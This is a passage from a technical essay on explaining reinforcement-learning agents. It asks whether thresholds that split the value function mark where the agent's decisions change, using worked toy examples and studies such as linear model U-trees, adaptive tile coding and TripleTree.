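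Greedy trees can also change a great deal from one run to the next. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, fitted trees to 127 software-engineering datasets and repeated the runs 20 times with different random seeds. With default settings, the repeated runs gave similar predictions for only 364 of 12,700 test cases. Better settings raised this to 1,740, but the trees' structures differed as much as before. Each tree learned from at most 200 labelled examples, so cuts based on 100,000 states should be steadier. Rayegan and colleagues accept differences in structure as long as the predictions agree. That is reasonable for a tree used to make recommendations, but a vocabulary of concepts needs stable thresholds because people read them directly.

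### Better cuts and better checks

Of these problems, the greedy search is the easiest to fix. *Exploratory Analysis of Functional Data via Clustering and Optimal Segmentation* (2010) describes an exact alternative, dynamic programming. If we sort the states by one feature, the best four intervals must be a last interval plus the best three intervals for the states before it. A program can therefore solve the problem for one interval, then two, then three, and keep the best solution for each number of intervals K. For n states, the basic method takes time proportional to Kn², according to *Fast Exact k-Means, k-Medians and Bregman Divergence Clustering in 1D* (2017), which uses the same recursion for clustering. With 100,000 states and four intervals, that is about 40 billion steps, but only about 4 million if we first group the states into 1,000 narrow bins. For three intervals on the straight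 line, the exact method reduces the remaining error from 15.6 to 11.1 percent, but it puts the boundaries at ⅓ and ⅔, where the value changes no faster than anywhere else.

To mark changes in the curve, a rule has to take its shape into account. Boutilier, Goldszmidt and Sabata (1999), in *Continuous Value Function Approximation for Sequential Bidding Policies*, faced this problem with an agent that bids in a series of auctions. They could calculate the value of the agent's remaining money only at selected amounts, so they joined these points with straight lines. Their first rule added a point halfway between the two neighbours that differed most in value. On V(x) = x, it would choose 0.5 and then 0.25 and 0.75, exactly as variance reduction does. They noted that such points are wasted on a linear stretch, because the line between the neighbours is already correct. Concepts use flat steps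 instead of sloping lines, so a cut on a linear stretch does reduce the error, but it doesn't mark a change in the curve's shape.

Boutilier and colleagues' second rule compares the value at each new point with the value the straight line predicted, and adds more points where the error was largest. This avoids adding points on linear stretches, but it can miss a steep rise between two plateaus, which is what a concept boundary should mark. The middle of such an S-shaped curve lies on the line between its ends, so the error there is zero. Checking the quarter points as well would reveal the rise. They thought such cases were rare, and they had not tested either rule in depth.

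Statisticians have other ways to account for the slope. Banerjee and McKeague's method also works with a sloping line on each side of the cut instead of two flat levels. If the curve is a straight line, every cut then fits equally well, so there is no threshold to report. Bühlmann and Yu examined a model that is flat up to some point and then slopes. They found that the error in locating the bend shrinks with the square root of n, so a bend can be located more precisely than the best flat-step cut on a smooth curve. Change-point methods assume that the curve contains a real jump. Banerjee and McKeague warn that these methods produce misleadingly narrow intervals if the curve is smooth, so they suit only features for which other evidence already points to a jump.

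The threshold needs an error margin, whichever rule places it. The usual way to estimate one is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples as large as the original data, with replacement, and recalculates the threshold for each. Bühlmann and Yu showed that the bootstrap does not give the right distribution for a cut on a smooth curve, but drawing much smaller samples without replacement does. The threshold's error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so thresholds from samples one-tenth the size vary about 2.2 times as much as thresholds from the full data, and we have to divide their spread by that factor. For an agent, it makes sense to draw whole flights, since states from the same flight are not independent.

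*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows how to report such a check. The study fitted small trees to individual features, then refitted them on five overlapping portions of the data. All five refits agreed on whether to split for 77 percent of 376 features, and on the whole tree structure for 71 percent. These figures cover which features the trees used, so a study of concept boundaries would also need to report how far the thresholds moved.

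Resampling flights tests the thresholds for only one trained agent. Training again from a different random seed produces another critic and another set of visited states, and both can move the thresholds. To explain one agent, we need thresholds that stay similar when we resample its flights, but to say that "fast descent" begins at -0.66 in Lunar Lander generally, we would need similar thresholds from many separately trained agents.

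## Why can value change where the decision does not, and the reverse?

A boundary can mark a sharp and stable change in value without showing what the agent does there. A greedy agent's V is its highest action value in a state, and the agent takes the action with that value. If we add 20 to all four action values, V rises by 20 and the agent still takes the same action. It takes a different action if we swap the highest value with a lower one, even though V stays the same. Jiang and colleagues write that their lander thresholds "capture critical control boundaries", which is a claim about decisions, but they computed the thresholds from value alone.

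### Value without decision

An agent in a corridor of ten cells can step left or right. Stepping right out of cell 10 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. Each extra step from the exit multiplies the value by 0.9, so V is 1 in cell 10, 0.9 in cell 9 and 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, in cell 1. Stepping left only postpones the reward, so stepping right is the best action in every cell.

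| Cell | Q(right), which equals V | Q(left) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

An agent that walks the corridor from end to end visits each cell once per episode, so all cells count equally. The cut that most reduces the variance in value falls between cells 6 and 7 and removes 76 percent of it. Calling the two intervals "far" and "near" would help someone who wants to know how soon the reward will come. But it would be misleading to say that the agent goes right because it is near the exit, since it also goes right when it is far away.

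In any task with a discounted reward at the end of a long approach, the value rises as the agent nears the reward, even if the agent takes the same action throughout.

### Decision without value

Suppose an agent faces two doors and a light. A prize worth 10 is behind the left door when the light is red and behind the right door when it is green, and the other door has nothing behind it. The action values for left and right are (10, 0) under the red light and (0, 10) under the green one. The best action therefore changes from left to right with the light, while V is 10 in both states.

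The light is the only thing this agent needs to look at, but variance reduction cannot find it. All the values are 10, so their variance is zero and no cut can reduce it. The same-sign function was a milder problem, because cutting on both of its features would have explained all the variance. Here, more cuts, more data or a better search would not help, because taking the maximum over Q removes the difference between the two states. The separate action values still show that difference. Q(left) drops from 10 to 0 when the light changes, and the Q-distance between the states is 10.

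### The tilt example

A tilting craft combines both problems. Let t be its tilt, where 0 is upright, and suppose the agent visits all tilts between -1 and 1 equally often. Let the value be V(t) = -|t|, which is highest when the craft is upright. The agent corrects a tilt by turning the craft the other way, so its action flips at t = 0. Anyone explaining this agent would want a boundary there, between "leaning left" and "leaning right".

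A cut at 0 produces two mirror-image halves, each with a mean value of -0.5. Because variance reduction depends on the difference between the two means, this cut scores zero, the lowest possible score.

For a cut at some point c between 0 and 1, the quantities in the shorter formula are:

- share of states to the right of the cut: (1 − c)/2, with a mean value of −(1 + c)/2
- share of states to the left of the cut: (1 + c)/2, with a mean value of −(1 + c²)/(2(1 + c))
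- difference between the two means: c/(1 + c)

Multiplying the shares by the squared difference gives

VR(c) = c²(1 − c) / (4(1 + c))

The score is 0 at c = 0, rises, and falls back to 0 at c = 1. Setting its derivative to zero gives c² + c − 1 = 0, so the best cut is at c = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. By symmetry, a cut at -0.62 is equally good, and either one removes 27 percent of the variance. A cut at 0.62 separates craft that lean far to one side from all the others, including those that lean just as far to the other side. Tilts of 0.6 and -0.6 end up in the same interval, although the agent takes opposite actions at those two tilts.

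Adding more cuts does not fix this. If the first cut falls at 0.62, the next two fall at about -0.53 and 0.36. The interval from -0.53 to 0.36 still contains the point where the action flips, even though the three cuts together remove about 80 percent of the variance.

Variance reduction will never put a boundary at a peak, however many intervals we allow, as long as the average value varies continuously and the tilts don't pile up at a single point. The tilts don't have to be evenly spread, as we assumed earlier. Banerjee and McKeague's condition requires the value at a best cut to lie halfway between the means on its two sides, but the value at the top of a peak is higher than both means.

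The published tilt thresholds for Lunar Lander are -0.08, 0.07 and 0.13. As in the example, one threshold is on one side of zero and two are on the other. The interval from -0.08 to 0.07 contains zero, as well as the thresholds of -0.05 and 0.01 that the expert in the study by Das and colleagues took from a different agent's behaviour.

This doesn't prove that the peak caused the arrangement. The lander's tilts are not evenly spread, value also depends on seven other features, and a craft that has drifted off course may need to lean, which moves the point where the action flips. Turning speed is another reason for caution, because value might be expected to peak at zero there too, yet one of the turning-speed thresholds is 0.00. Craft at rest on the pad could explain that threshold, since they would add many high-value states with almost no rotation. Finding where the agent's action flips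 would require varying the tilt in recorded states and checking when a different action gets the network's highest output.

### When the two boundaries meet

The value function V contains some information about where the agent's decision changes. V is the maximum of Q over actions, so it follows one action's curve up to the switch and another's after it. If the action values change continuously, the two best ones are equal at the switch, so V does not jump there. But V usually has a kink at that point because the two curves have different slopes.

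Suppose a safe action is always worth 0 and a risky one is worth x, where x is spread evenly between -1 and 1. Then V(x) = max(0, x), which is flat up to 0 and rises from there. The agent switches from the safe action to the risky one at 0, where the slope of V changes, but the best cut by variance reduction is at about 0.37. A method that looks for changes in slope, such as the flat-then-sloping model that Bühlmann and Yu examined, would suit this case better.

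When the two action values slope in opposite directions, the value is lowest at the kink. For example, an agent in a corridor with an exit at each end has the lowest value in the middle, where it switches from heading left to heading right. If the value rises evenly on both sides, its graph is the tilt example upside down. Flipping the sign of every value leaves all variances unchanged, so the best first cuts are again at 0.62 on either side of the middle.

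A switch between smooth action values can only bend V upwards, as in these two examples. The peak in the tilt example therefore comes from a kink at zero in the action values themselves, as would happen if the reward subtracted points for the size of the tilt. So even if a method finds every kink in V, V alone is not enough to identify which ones mark a switch.

The two kinds of boundary coincide when an action's value jumps. Imagine a robot that can either return to its charger, which is always worth 2, or fetch a parcel. Fetching is worth 10 if the battery is at least 30 percent charged and -10 if it is lower, because the robot then stops on the way. V is 2 below 30 percent and 10 at or above it, and the best action switches at the same point. Variance reduction cuts at 30 percent, which removes all the variance in V.

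The changes in value and decision separate again when the charge needed for the trip is slightly uncertain. If the trip takes between 20 and 40 percent of the charge, with every amount equally likely, the expected value of fetching rises steadily from -10 at 20 percent to 10 at 40 percent. It overtakes the value of returning at 32 percent, so the agent switches from returning to fetching there. If all charges from 0 to 100 percent are equally common, the best cut in the value function is at about 36 percent. A robot with 34 percent left would fall into the lower interval, which we might call "low battery", and still go for the parcel.

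How often real value functions jump depends on the system. *On The Continuity And Smoothness Of The Value Function* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) shows that under relatively weak assumptions a value function is Hölder continuous, meaning it can be very steep but cannot jump. The paper also shows that slightly disturbing a system can smooth out points where its value function has no well-defined slope. The robot with the fixed 30 percent requirement must break one of the paper's continuity assumptions.

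*Nonsmooth Optimal Value and Policy Functions in Mechanical Systems* (2020) shows that value and policy functions are generally not smooth for robots that walk or handle objects, because contact between solid bodies can change their motion abruptly. The lander also touches the ground, so a sharp change in value near touchdown would not be surprising. Showing that the decision changes at the same point would still require a record of the agent's actions.

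### The action gap

The action gap of a state is the difference between its best and second-best action values. It determines how wrong a critic can be before the agent makes a different choice. Suppose the true values of two actions are 12 and 0, and the critic estimates them as 52 and 40. The critic overestimates the state's value by 40, but the gap is still 12, so the agent still picks the better action. If the errors differ between the actions, the agent still picks the better action as long as each error is smaller than half the gap. In this example, the estimate for the better action would stay above 6 and the estimate for the other would stay below 6.

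*Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) uses this idea to explain why agents often behave almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. In its example, an algorithm improved its value estimates in repeated sweeps over a chain of 500 states, with γ = 0.95. After k sweeps, the largest error had shrunk roughly in proportion to 0.95^k, but the loss in performance had shrunk faster, roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). After 50 sweeps, these factors are about 0.08 and 0.009.

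A moderate error in the estimated values doesn't change the agent's choice where the gap between the action values is large. Where the gap is tiny, the agent may choose the wrong action, but that action is almost as good. Farahmand proved for tasks with two actions that the loss is at most a constant times the largest error raised to the power 1 + ζ, where a larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer. If the share of states with a gap below t is proportional to t, then ζ is 1, and halving the error divides the bound by four. If we assume nothing about the gaps, ζ is 0, and halving the error only halves the bound.

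The action gap can also be small when states differ greatly in value. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating earns a reward of 1 but leads with probability ½ to a bad state, whose value is low enough to make eating worse than abstaining by a small amount ε. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the two states have values of 0 and about -2.04, while the action gap in the first state is 0.01. An error slightly larger than 0.01 can make the agent eat cake every time. That is the worst possible policy in this task, but it lowers expected return by only about 0.02.

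Bellemare and colleagues argue that action gaps may be crucial when an agent acts at short intervals. Their simulated bicycle has to travel one kilometre in steps of a hundredth of a second. A successful ride typically takes 50,000 steps or more, so a single step contributes very little to the outcome. They estimated values on a coarse grid where each cell covered a tenth of a full turn in the angle to the goal, but a single step typically changed that angle by less than a two-thousandth of a turn.

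The lander chooses an engine about 50 times a second, so we would expect small gaps there too. Most of the variance in the critic's values would then come from the craft's position and speed, and very little from which engine it fires next. A method that explains as much of that variance as possible would gain little from placing its cuts specifically where the choice of engine changes.

We also can't tell from V how robust a decision is. Bellemare and colleagues changed the learning rule so that it lowers the values of inferior actions while keeping the optimal value of each state. In a bicycle-riding task, the new rule produced policies that balanced and reached the goal after fewer rounds of computation. When a task is small enough to store every state separately, the old and new rules end with the same V but different action gaps. Value-based concepts would therefore be identical for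 agents trained with either rule if they visited the same states.

### What different groupings preserve

Cutting features into intervals groups states together, and state abstraction theory covers which states a grouping must keep apart. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five types of abstraction. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of a task with states, actions and rewards.) *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, restates the types and their properties. The table orders the types from strictest to loosest, and states that satisfy one row's requirement also satisfy those below it.

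| States in a group share | Is the best plan for the groups optimal in the real task? | What happens when Q-learning uses the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and transitions for every action | yes | it converges to an optimal policy |
| action values under every policy | yes | it converges to an optimal policy |
| action values under the optimal policy | yes | it converges to an optimal policy |
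| the best action and its value | yes | it may not converge unless the agent's behaviour is fixed, but the greedy policy is optimal |
| the best action only | not always | it can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The failure in the last row occurs one step before the agent reaches a group whose states share a best action, when it chooses which of those states to enter. Suppose an agent can take a toll road, which costs 1, to a chest containing 10, or a free road to a chest containing 1. The best action at either chest is to open it, so this rule puts the two chest states in one group. Both roads then seem to lead to something worth 5.5, the average of the two chests, so the agent takes the free road and ends up with 1 instead of 9 (ignoring discounting).

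Walsh and colleagues give a grid world in which the abstractions keep different features. The state consists of a horizontal position X, a vertical position Y, a colour and a counter. Grouping states by best action keeps only X. Grouping them by best action and its value keeps X and Y, so Y affects how much reward the agent can expect but not what it should do. Grouping them by all the optimal action values also keeps the colour. One action changes the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour, so the colour affects that action's value even though the best policy doesn't depend on it.

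None of the five types groups states by V alone. Doing so would put the red-light and green-light states together, and an agent that acted on that group would win the prize only half the time. The fourth row combines V with the best action. If we draw boundaries wherever either one changes, the states in each group share both, and the guarantee of an optimal plan holds. Jong and Stone proposed grouping by best action alone, which they called policy irrelevance.

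An explanation has a different purpose, since the agent still uses the full state and only the reader is limited to the groups. The table still shows what a reader could work out from the concept names. A reader could forecast the return from value-based groups and the next move from groups based on the best action, but would need groups that preserve all the action values to judge how much worse the alternatives were.

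### How much can a rough grouping cost?

In a task with continuous features, hardly any two states match exactly, so these definitions would leave almost every state in a group of its own. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, a revised version of a 2016 conference paper, allow small differences. One of their rules groups states only if their Q-distance under the optimal policy is at most ε, which means that no action's value may differ by more than ε between any two states of a group. They prove that an agent which plans with such groups loses, from any starting state, at most

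2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with an optimal agent. The bound assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1.

The two factors of 1/(1 − γ) come from different steps of the argument. The action values computed for the groups can differ from the true ones by up to ε/(1 − γ), because small errors add up over future steps. When the agent compares two actions, it may overestimate one and underestimate the other, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. The agent can repeat such a mistake at every step, and summing the discounted losses gives the second factor.

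With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound on the agent's loss is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000. But if no reward exceeds 1, no agent can earn a return above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is meaningless. Abel and colleagues point out that this happens once the bound reaches the maximum possible return, when ε = (1 − γ)/2.

| γ | Highest possible return | Bound on the loss at ε = 0.1 | The bound says something only if ε is below |
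|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.005 |

Lunar Lander's rewards run from roughly -100 to 100, so we must divide them by about 200 to use the bound. At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.005 then corresponds to about one point. The value of each engine would have to vary by no more than a point across all the states in a group, in a task where a good flight earns 200. Dividing each feature into four intervals is very unlikely to achieve that.

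Variance reduction lowers the average squared spread of V, but this doesn't control ε, because the bound needs a limit on the largest difference in any action value. If V differs by 20 between two states, at least one action value must differ by 20 or more. But when V is equal, the action values can still differ by any amount, as they do under the red and green lights. Raman and colleagues therefore select concepts using Q-distance instead of V.

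Theorists are still working on how to guarantee that a policy optimised for grouped states remains optimal in the original task. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* compares two ways of turning a policy for groups back into one for individual states. One has a provably better guarantee and also performed much better in experiments, which the paper attributes partly to the action gap.

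The actual loss can be small even when the bound is too large to be useful. If we merge all ten cells of the corridor into one group, the Q-distance between the corridor's ends is 0.61. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is then more than 120, although the agent can earn at most 1. The actual loss is zero because stepping right from the merged group sometimes earns the reward and stepping left never does, so the agent still walks right to the exit.

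## What happened when value rules and policy rules were compared?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have written algorithms that automatically cut state features into intervals. Some place the cuts where value changes, and others where the agent's choice of action would change. Most were meant to help agents learn faster, which affects how to interpret the results, because a learning agent has to act on the intervals it is given.

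### Trees that split on value

Chapman and Kaelbling's G algorithm (1991) worked on states made of bits. It started with all states in one group and split a group on a bit when a statistical test showed that the bit affected reward or value. Uther and Veloso's Continuous U Tree (1998) similarly split groups at thresholds on continuous features. It recorded the agent's moves in each leaf of the tree (a group not split further), estimated how likely the agent was to move from one leaf to another, and computed the leaves' values from those estimates.

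In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) used this kind of tree to explain a deep Q-network. They trained the trees to imitate the network's action values, with one tree per action and a linear formula in each leaf. When adjusting a leaf's formula no longer helps enough, the algorithm splits the leaf at the threshold that leaves the least variance in the Q-values. They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole distribution of values on the two sides and can detect a difference in spread even when the averages are equal. They kept the variance test because it also worked well and its computing time grows in proportion to the amount of data, while that of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test grows with the square.

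Each leaf's formula can follow a slope, but the algorithm scores cuts on the Q-values without accounting for how well the formula already fits them. Where the Q-values follow a straight line, the best-scoring cut is therefore still in the middle.

Liu and colleagues measured how closely each tree reproduced the network's Q-values and how well it played when they used it to choose the action with the highest predicted value. One of their tasks was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one slope of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. The agent loses one point for each step. The table shows the network and four of the trees they trained on its recorded experience.

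| Model | Average error in Q | Average score in play |
|---|---|---|
| M5 tree with linear formulas | 0.183 | -178.72 |
| M5 tree with constant values | 0.265 | -200.00 |
| CART, a standard regression tree | 0.284 | -157.19 |
| Linear model U-tree | 0.467 | -154.57 |
| Original network | none | -126.43 |

The linear model U-tree had the largest error of the four and played best. The M5 tree with constant values had a much smaller error but scored -200, most likely because its car never reached the top before time ran out. Accuracy still matters to some extent, since two other trees had errors above 2 and also played badly. In a pole-balancing task, the linear model U-tree had both the smallest error and the best score.

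Liu and colleagues blame the training data. The network made many poor choices early in its training, and the M5 and CART trees gave those early records the same weight as later ones. The linear model U-tree fitted the recent records more closely, when the network was playing well. Small differences between action values may also have contributed. An error of 0.183 is small when an action is worth about -29, as in one of the leaves they show, but two such errors in opposite directions can reverse the choice between actions whose values differ by less than about 0.37.

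The same caution applies to their ranking of features. They add up the variance reduction from all the splits on a feature, then increase the total by up to a factor of two depending on the feature's weight in the linear formula. In the pole-balancing task, the pole's angle ranks first with a score of 30,542 and the speed of its tip ranks last with 2,954. These scores measure how informative each feature is about action values, so the lowest-ranked feature can still determine which way the agent pushes.

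### How far a cut's effects reach

These trees evaluate a cut using the values inside the group it divides. Munos and Moore (1999), in *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, also consider how the group affects the rest of the task. Their first measure, influence, is how much a change at one state alters the value of other states. In the ten-cell corridor from the previous section, adding 0.1 to the reward for leaving cell 10 raises the value of every cell, by 0.1 in cell 10 and about 0.04 in cell 1. The same bonus for leaving cell 1 changes only the value of cell 1, as long as the agent keeps stepping right.

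Their other measure, variance, is the spread of the returns that could follow from one state. This differs from variance reduction, which uses the spread of estimated values across many states. Munos and Moore studied tasks without randomness, so the spread comes from the coarse grid, which groups situations that lead to different returns. For example, the robot needs exactly 30 percent charge to fetch a parcel. If one grid cell covers charges from 25 to 35 percent, half of those charges lead to a return of 2 and half to a return of 10, so the cell's mean is 6 and its standard deviation is 4.

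Munos and Moore combined the two measures into one rule, which refines the grid where the outcome is uncertain and that uncertainty affects many other states. They demonstrated it on a car that has to climb a hill and on two tasks with four features, one with a space shuttle and one with two aeroplanes.

Influence is a doubtful criterion for choosing where to place cuts in an explanation. In the corridor, using it would put more cuts near the exit, because errors there spread to every other cell. That is sensible for an algorithm with limited memory, but a reader gains little from having several words for "near the exit" when the agent steps right everywhere.

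### Two rules in one algorithm

The idea of refining a grid where decisions change is also old. Reynolds called it "decision boundary partitioning" in *Adaptive Resolution Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In *Adaptive Tile Coding for Value Function Approximation* (2007), Whiteson, Taylor and Stone used a value rule and a policy rule in the same algorithm, so the two agents differed only in where they split the grid.

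Tile coding divides the state space into rectangles, called tiles, and stores a value for each. Whiteson and colleagues' agent started with four large tiles and had a model of the task, so it could calculate where each action would lead. It repeatedly drew a random state, computed the highest sum of reward and discounted next value that any action would give, and moved the value of that state's tile a tenth of the way towards the result. After 50 updates in a row without a new lowest error for any tile, the agent treated learning as stalled and split one tile in half.

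For each possible cut, the agent also kept separate value estimates for the two halves that the cut would produce. The value criterion selects the cut whose halves differ most in estimated value, which is close to variance reduction. Each cut is in the middle of a tile and random states fall equally often on both sides, so the variance reduction within the tile is a quarter of the squared difference between the halves' estimated values. The value criterion and variance reduction therefore choose the same feature for any one tile. They can disagree about which tile to cut, because variance reduction over all the states would give large tiles more weight and the value criterion ignores size.

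The policy criterion counts how often a cut would change the agent's choice. In one of the paper's examples, the agent prefers action 2, which leads to a tile worth 17.6, to action 1, which leads to a tile with a lower value. Cutting the lower-valued tile would raise the estimate for the state that action 1 reaches to 19.2. The agent would then prefer action 1, so the cut gains one point. Once learning has stalled, the agent makes the cut with the most points.

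Whiteson and colleagues tested both criteria in mountain car and in puddle world, where a robot has to reach the upper right corner of a field while avoiding two puddles. The robot loses one point per step, and the penalty for standing in a puddle increases the deeper the robot is inside it. They ran 25 independent trials per criterion in each task. For comparison, they also tried 18 fixed tile layouts. The agent learned a good policy with only six of these in mountain car and seven in puddle world.

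Agents consistently learned good policies with either criterion, but those using the policy criterion learned better ones, which were close to optimal in both tasks. Whiteson and colleagues inspected the final tiles to find out why.

| Task | Smallest tiles under the value criterion | Smallest tiles under the policy criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | along a spiral outward from the centre, which follows the car as it rocks back and forth | in the centre and near each corner |
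| Puddle world | in and around the puddles and next to the goal | towards the right side, with the largest tiles in the puddles |

The value criterion worked as designed, placing small tiles along the spiral and at the puddles, where value changes fastest. But the agent mostly takes the same action throughout those regions, so the small tiles there did little to improve its policy. The policy criterion placed small tiles where the best action varies.

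The policy criterion also has a weakness, visible on the right side of puddle world. "Up" and "right" are intermingled there, and since the goal is in the upper right corner, the two moves are probably often almost equally good. The criterion counts every change of action the same, however much the choice matters. The vocabulary of an explanation could therefore be full of distinctions that are true of the agent but of little interest to readers.

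Some of the method's success came from learning roughly at first and refining later, not just from the final tiles. Whiteson and colleagues took the best layouts found with the policy criterion, erased the values and let the agents learn again without further cuts. These agents learned much more slowly than those that had started with four tiles. Both criteria shared the advantage of starting roughly, so it does not explain the difference between them.

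### A result that did not repeat

Scopes and Kudenko's *Automated Mixed Resolution Tiling* (2015) used adaptive tile coding as a baseline for their own method and found the opposite ranking. They wanted agents that could learn without a model of the task, so they changed the original program. Their agents played whole episodes instead of updating random states, and learned action values instead of state values. The modified policy criterion counted how often a half-tile's own action values would change the choice of action. In puddle world, the better criterion was the one they call "Difference", which must be the value criterion. In mountain car, adaptive tile coding did so badly that they left it out of their graph.

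This is weaker evidence than the original comparison. Scopes and Kudenko were not trying to compare the criteria, they give no figures for the one that did worse, and they changed several things at once. Still, it means the advantage of the policy criterion depends on how the agent learns. Whiteson and colleagues themselves mention a similar finding from later work by Munos and Moore, that using the policy to decide where to split works well only when combined with a value-based rule.

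A likely reason is that a learning agent has not yet learned the right policy. If its values are wrong, its preferred action changes in the wrong places, and a policy rule refines the grid there.

Another experiment by Scopes and Kudenko shows why a learner may need cuts unrelated to its decisions. An agent started in the middle of a small grid and could leave by any side. One side gave a reward of 10 and the others gave 5. The researchers divided the grid into strips running either across the direct path to the best side or along it. On a five-by-five grid, agents with strips across the path received an average reward of 9.51 over 25 runs. Agents with strips along the path averaged 5.01, so they nearly always left by a side that gave 5.

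With the experiment's discount of 0.9, the best action in every cell of this grid is to head for the side with the reward of 10, so describing the policy requires no cuts. But the value rises along the path, and an agent whose strip covers the whole path has to give the same value to states near the reward and far from it. It keeps updating its estimate from itself, which Scopes and Kudenko had already shown to make learning unstable. The strips across the path separate states by value and let information about the reward travel back one tile at a time.

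A trained agent no longer needs this help. We can run it on any recorded state and see which action it takes, so a rule that places cuts according to the agent's actions can use the policy it has learned. Policy rules could therefore be more useful for explanation than the experiments on learning suggest. Those experiments also don't show that value cuts that speed up learning would make good boundaries for named concepts.

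Some researchers do without a value function even during learning. In *Policy Tree*, Das Gupta, Talvitie and Bowling grow a representation of the policy itself. They point out that representing the policy directly often takes fewer parameters to learn a good one. If the same holds for explanations, we would expect to need fewer words to describe what an agent does than to describe its expected return.

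### Scoring action, value and motion together

In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) aimed to explain agents that were already trained, and argued that there is no need to choose between value and action. They grew a single decision tree whose leaves should be uniform in the agent's action, its return, and the change in state over the next step, which they called the derivative. They knew of one earlier tree that combined action and value, but its creators, Saghezchi and Asadpour (2010), had not explored the implications.

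For each candidate threshold, TripleTree computes how much the split reduces the impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. For return, the impurity is the variance. For the change in state, it is the sum of the variances of all the features' changes, scaled so that features with large numbers do not dominate. For an agent with a few distinct actions, it is the Gini impurity, which equals 1 − Σ pₐ², where pₐ is the share of states in which the agent takes action a. The Gini impurity is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 0.5 if it divides its choices evenly between two actions. The overall score of a split is

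Score = θ_A · ΔA / A₀ + θ_V · ΔV / V₀ + θ_D · ΔD / D₀

ΔA, ΔV and ΔD are the reductions in impurity for action, value and derivative. A₀, V₀ and D₀ are the impurities of the whole dataset, and they put the three terms on a common scale. The weights θ set how much each term counts. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, TripleTree is an ordinary tree for predicting actions, and with 0, 1 and 0 it splits on value alone.

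In TripleTree, Bewley and Lawry treat the agent as a black box and, instead of using a critic, add up the discounted rewards it collected after each recorded state. Their value splits therefore mark changes in the return the agent received, while those of Jiang and colleagues mark changes in the critic's estimate of the return.

The tilt example shows what the mixture can fix. There, value is highest when the craft is upright, the action flips at a tilt of 0, and variance reduction never cuts at 0. If we use only the action and value terms, a cut at tilt c, between 0 and 1, scores

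(1 − c) / (1 + c) · (θ_A + 3 θ_V c²)

With equal weights, the best cut is at 0, where the action flips. But if the value weight is more than 8/3 times the action weight, the first cut moves to one side. With weights of 0.2 for action and 0.6 for value, the first cut is at about 0.52, the second at about -0.45, and the third at 0. After only the first two cuts, some left and right tilts still have the same name.

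Adding the third term, the derivative, may help. If the craft always turns back at the same rate, its motion also changes direction at 0, so the derivative term supports the same cut as the action term. With a derivative weight of 0.2, the first cut returns to 0.

### Results on a road and on the lander

Bewley and Lawry first tested TripleTree on a simulated road with a wall at each end. The state consists of a vehicle's position and speed, and the agent can accelerate slightly in either direction. It receives one reward or penalty for hitting the left wall, another for hitting the right wall, and a third in proportion to its speed. The researchers calculated an optimal policy for each of four versions of these rewards, recorded 10,000 samples from each policy, and grew trees of up to 200 leaves with different weights.

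In all four versions, the tree that split only on value predicted value best, and the tree that split only on action predicted action best. This is the most direct comparison in this line of work, because the agent was already trained and only the splitting rule changed. A tree that split only on the derivative also predicted actions very well, but this is specific to the road, where the action is an acceleration and so equals the change in speed.

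With equal weights, the tree eventually predicted actions almost as well as the action-only tree, but it needed more leaves to do so and was furthest behind at around 50 to 100 leaves. It remained noticeably worse than the value-only tree at predicting value. Bewley and Lawry conclude that this task tends to have regions where value varies a lot while the action and the motion do not. Cuts in those regions help to predict return but don't help to predict actions.

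The conflict was strongest when the penalty for hitting either wall was 100 points. The optimal agent then rocks back and forth around the middle of the road. Its value is high while it can keep doing this and low once a crash is coming, so its value changes most at the edge of the safe region. The policy, however, switches between accelerating left and accelerating right along a Z-shaped line.

The recordings may have exaggerated the differences in value. Each episode lasted 100 steps, and a state's return is the discounted sum of the rewards recorded after it. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, a state 50 steps from the end gets only about 40 percent of the return it would get in an endless episode. Unless Bewley and Lawry corrected for this, identical states would get different values depending on when they occurred. No choice of cuts could remove this variation, so it would raise the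 error of every tree.

As a compromise, they chose the weights that minimized the largest of the three prediction errors: 0.2 for action, 0.6 for value and 0.2 for the derivative. Value needed the largest weight because it was the hardest to predict with a shared tree. These weights are reasonable for a general-purpose model, but the tilt example shows their drawback when only a few cuts are available. Giving the action more weight would better suit someone who mainly wants to know what the agent will do next.

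Explanations generated from a mixed tree can also specify whether crossing a threshold would change the agent's action or the value, which a label such as "fast" does not. For one state on the road, Bewley and Lawry generate the explanation that the action would be different if the speed were at least 0.045. For another, the explanation is that the value would drop to 0.3 or less if the position were at least 2.64 and the speed at least 0.024.

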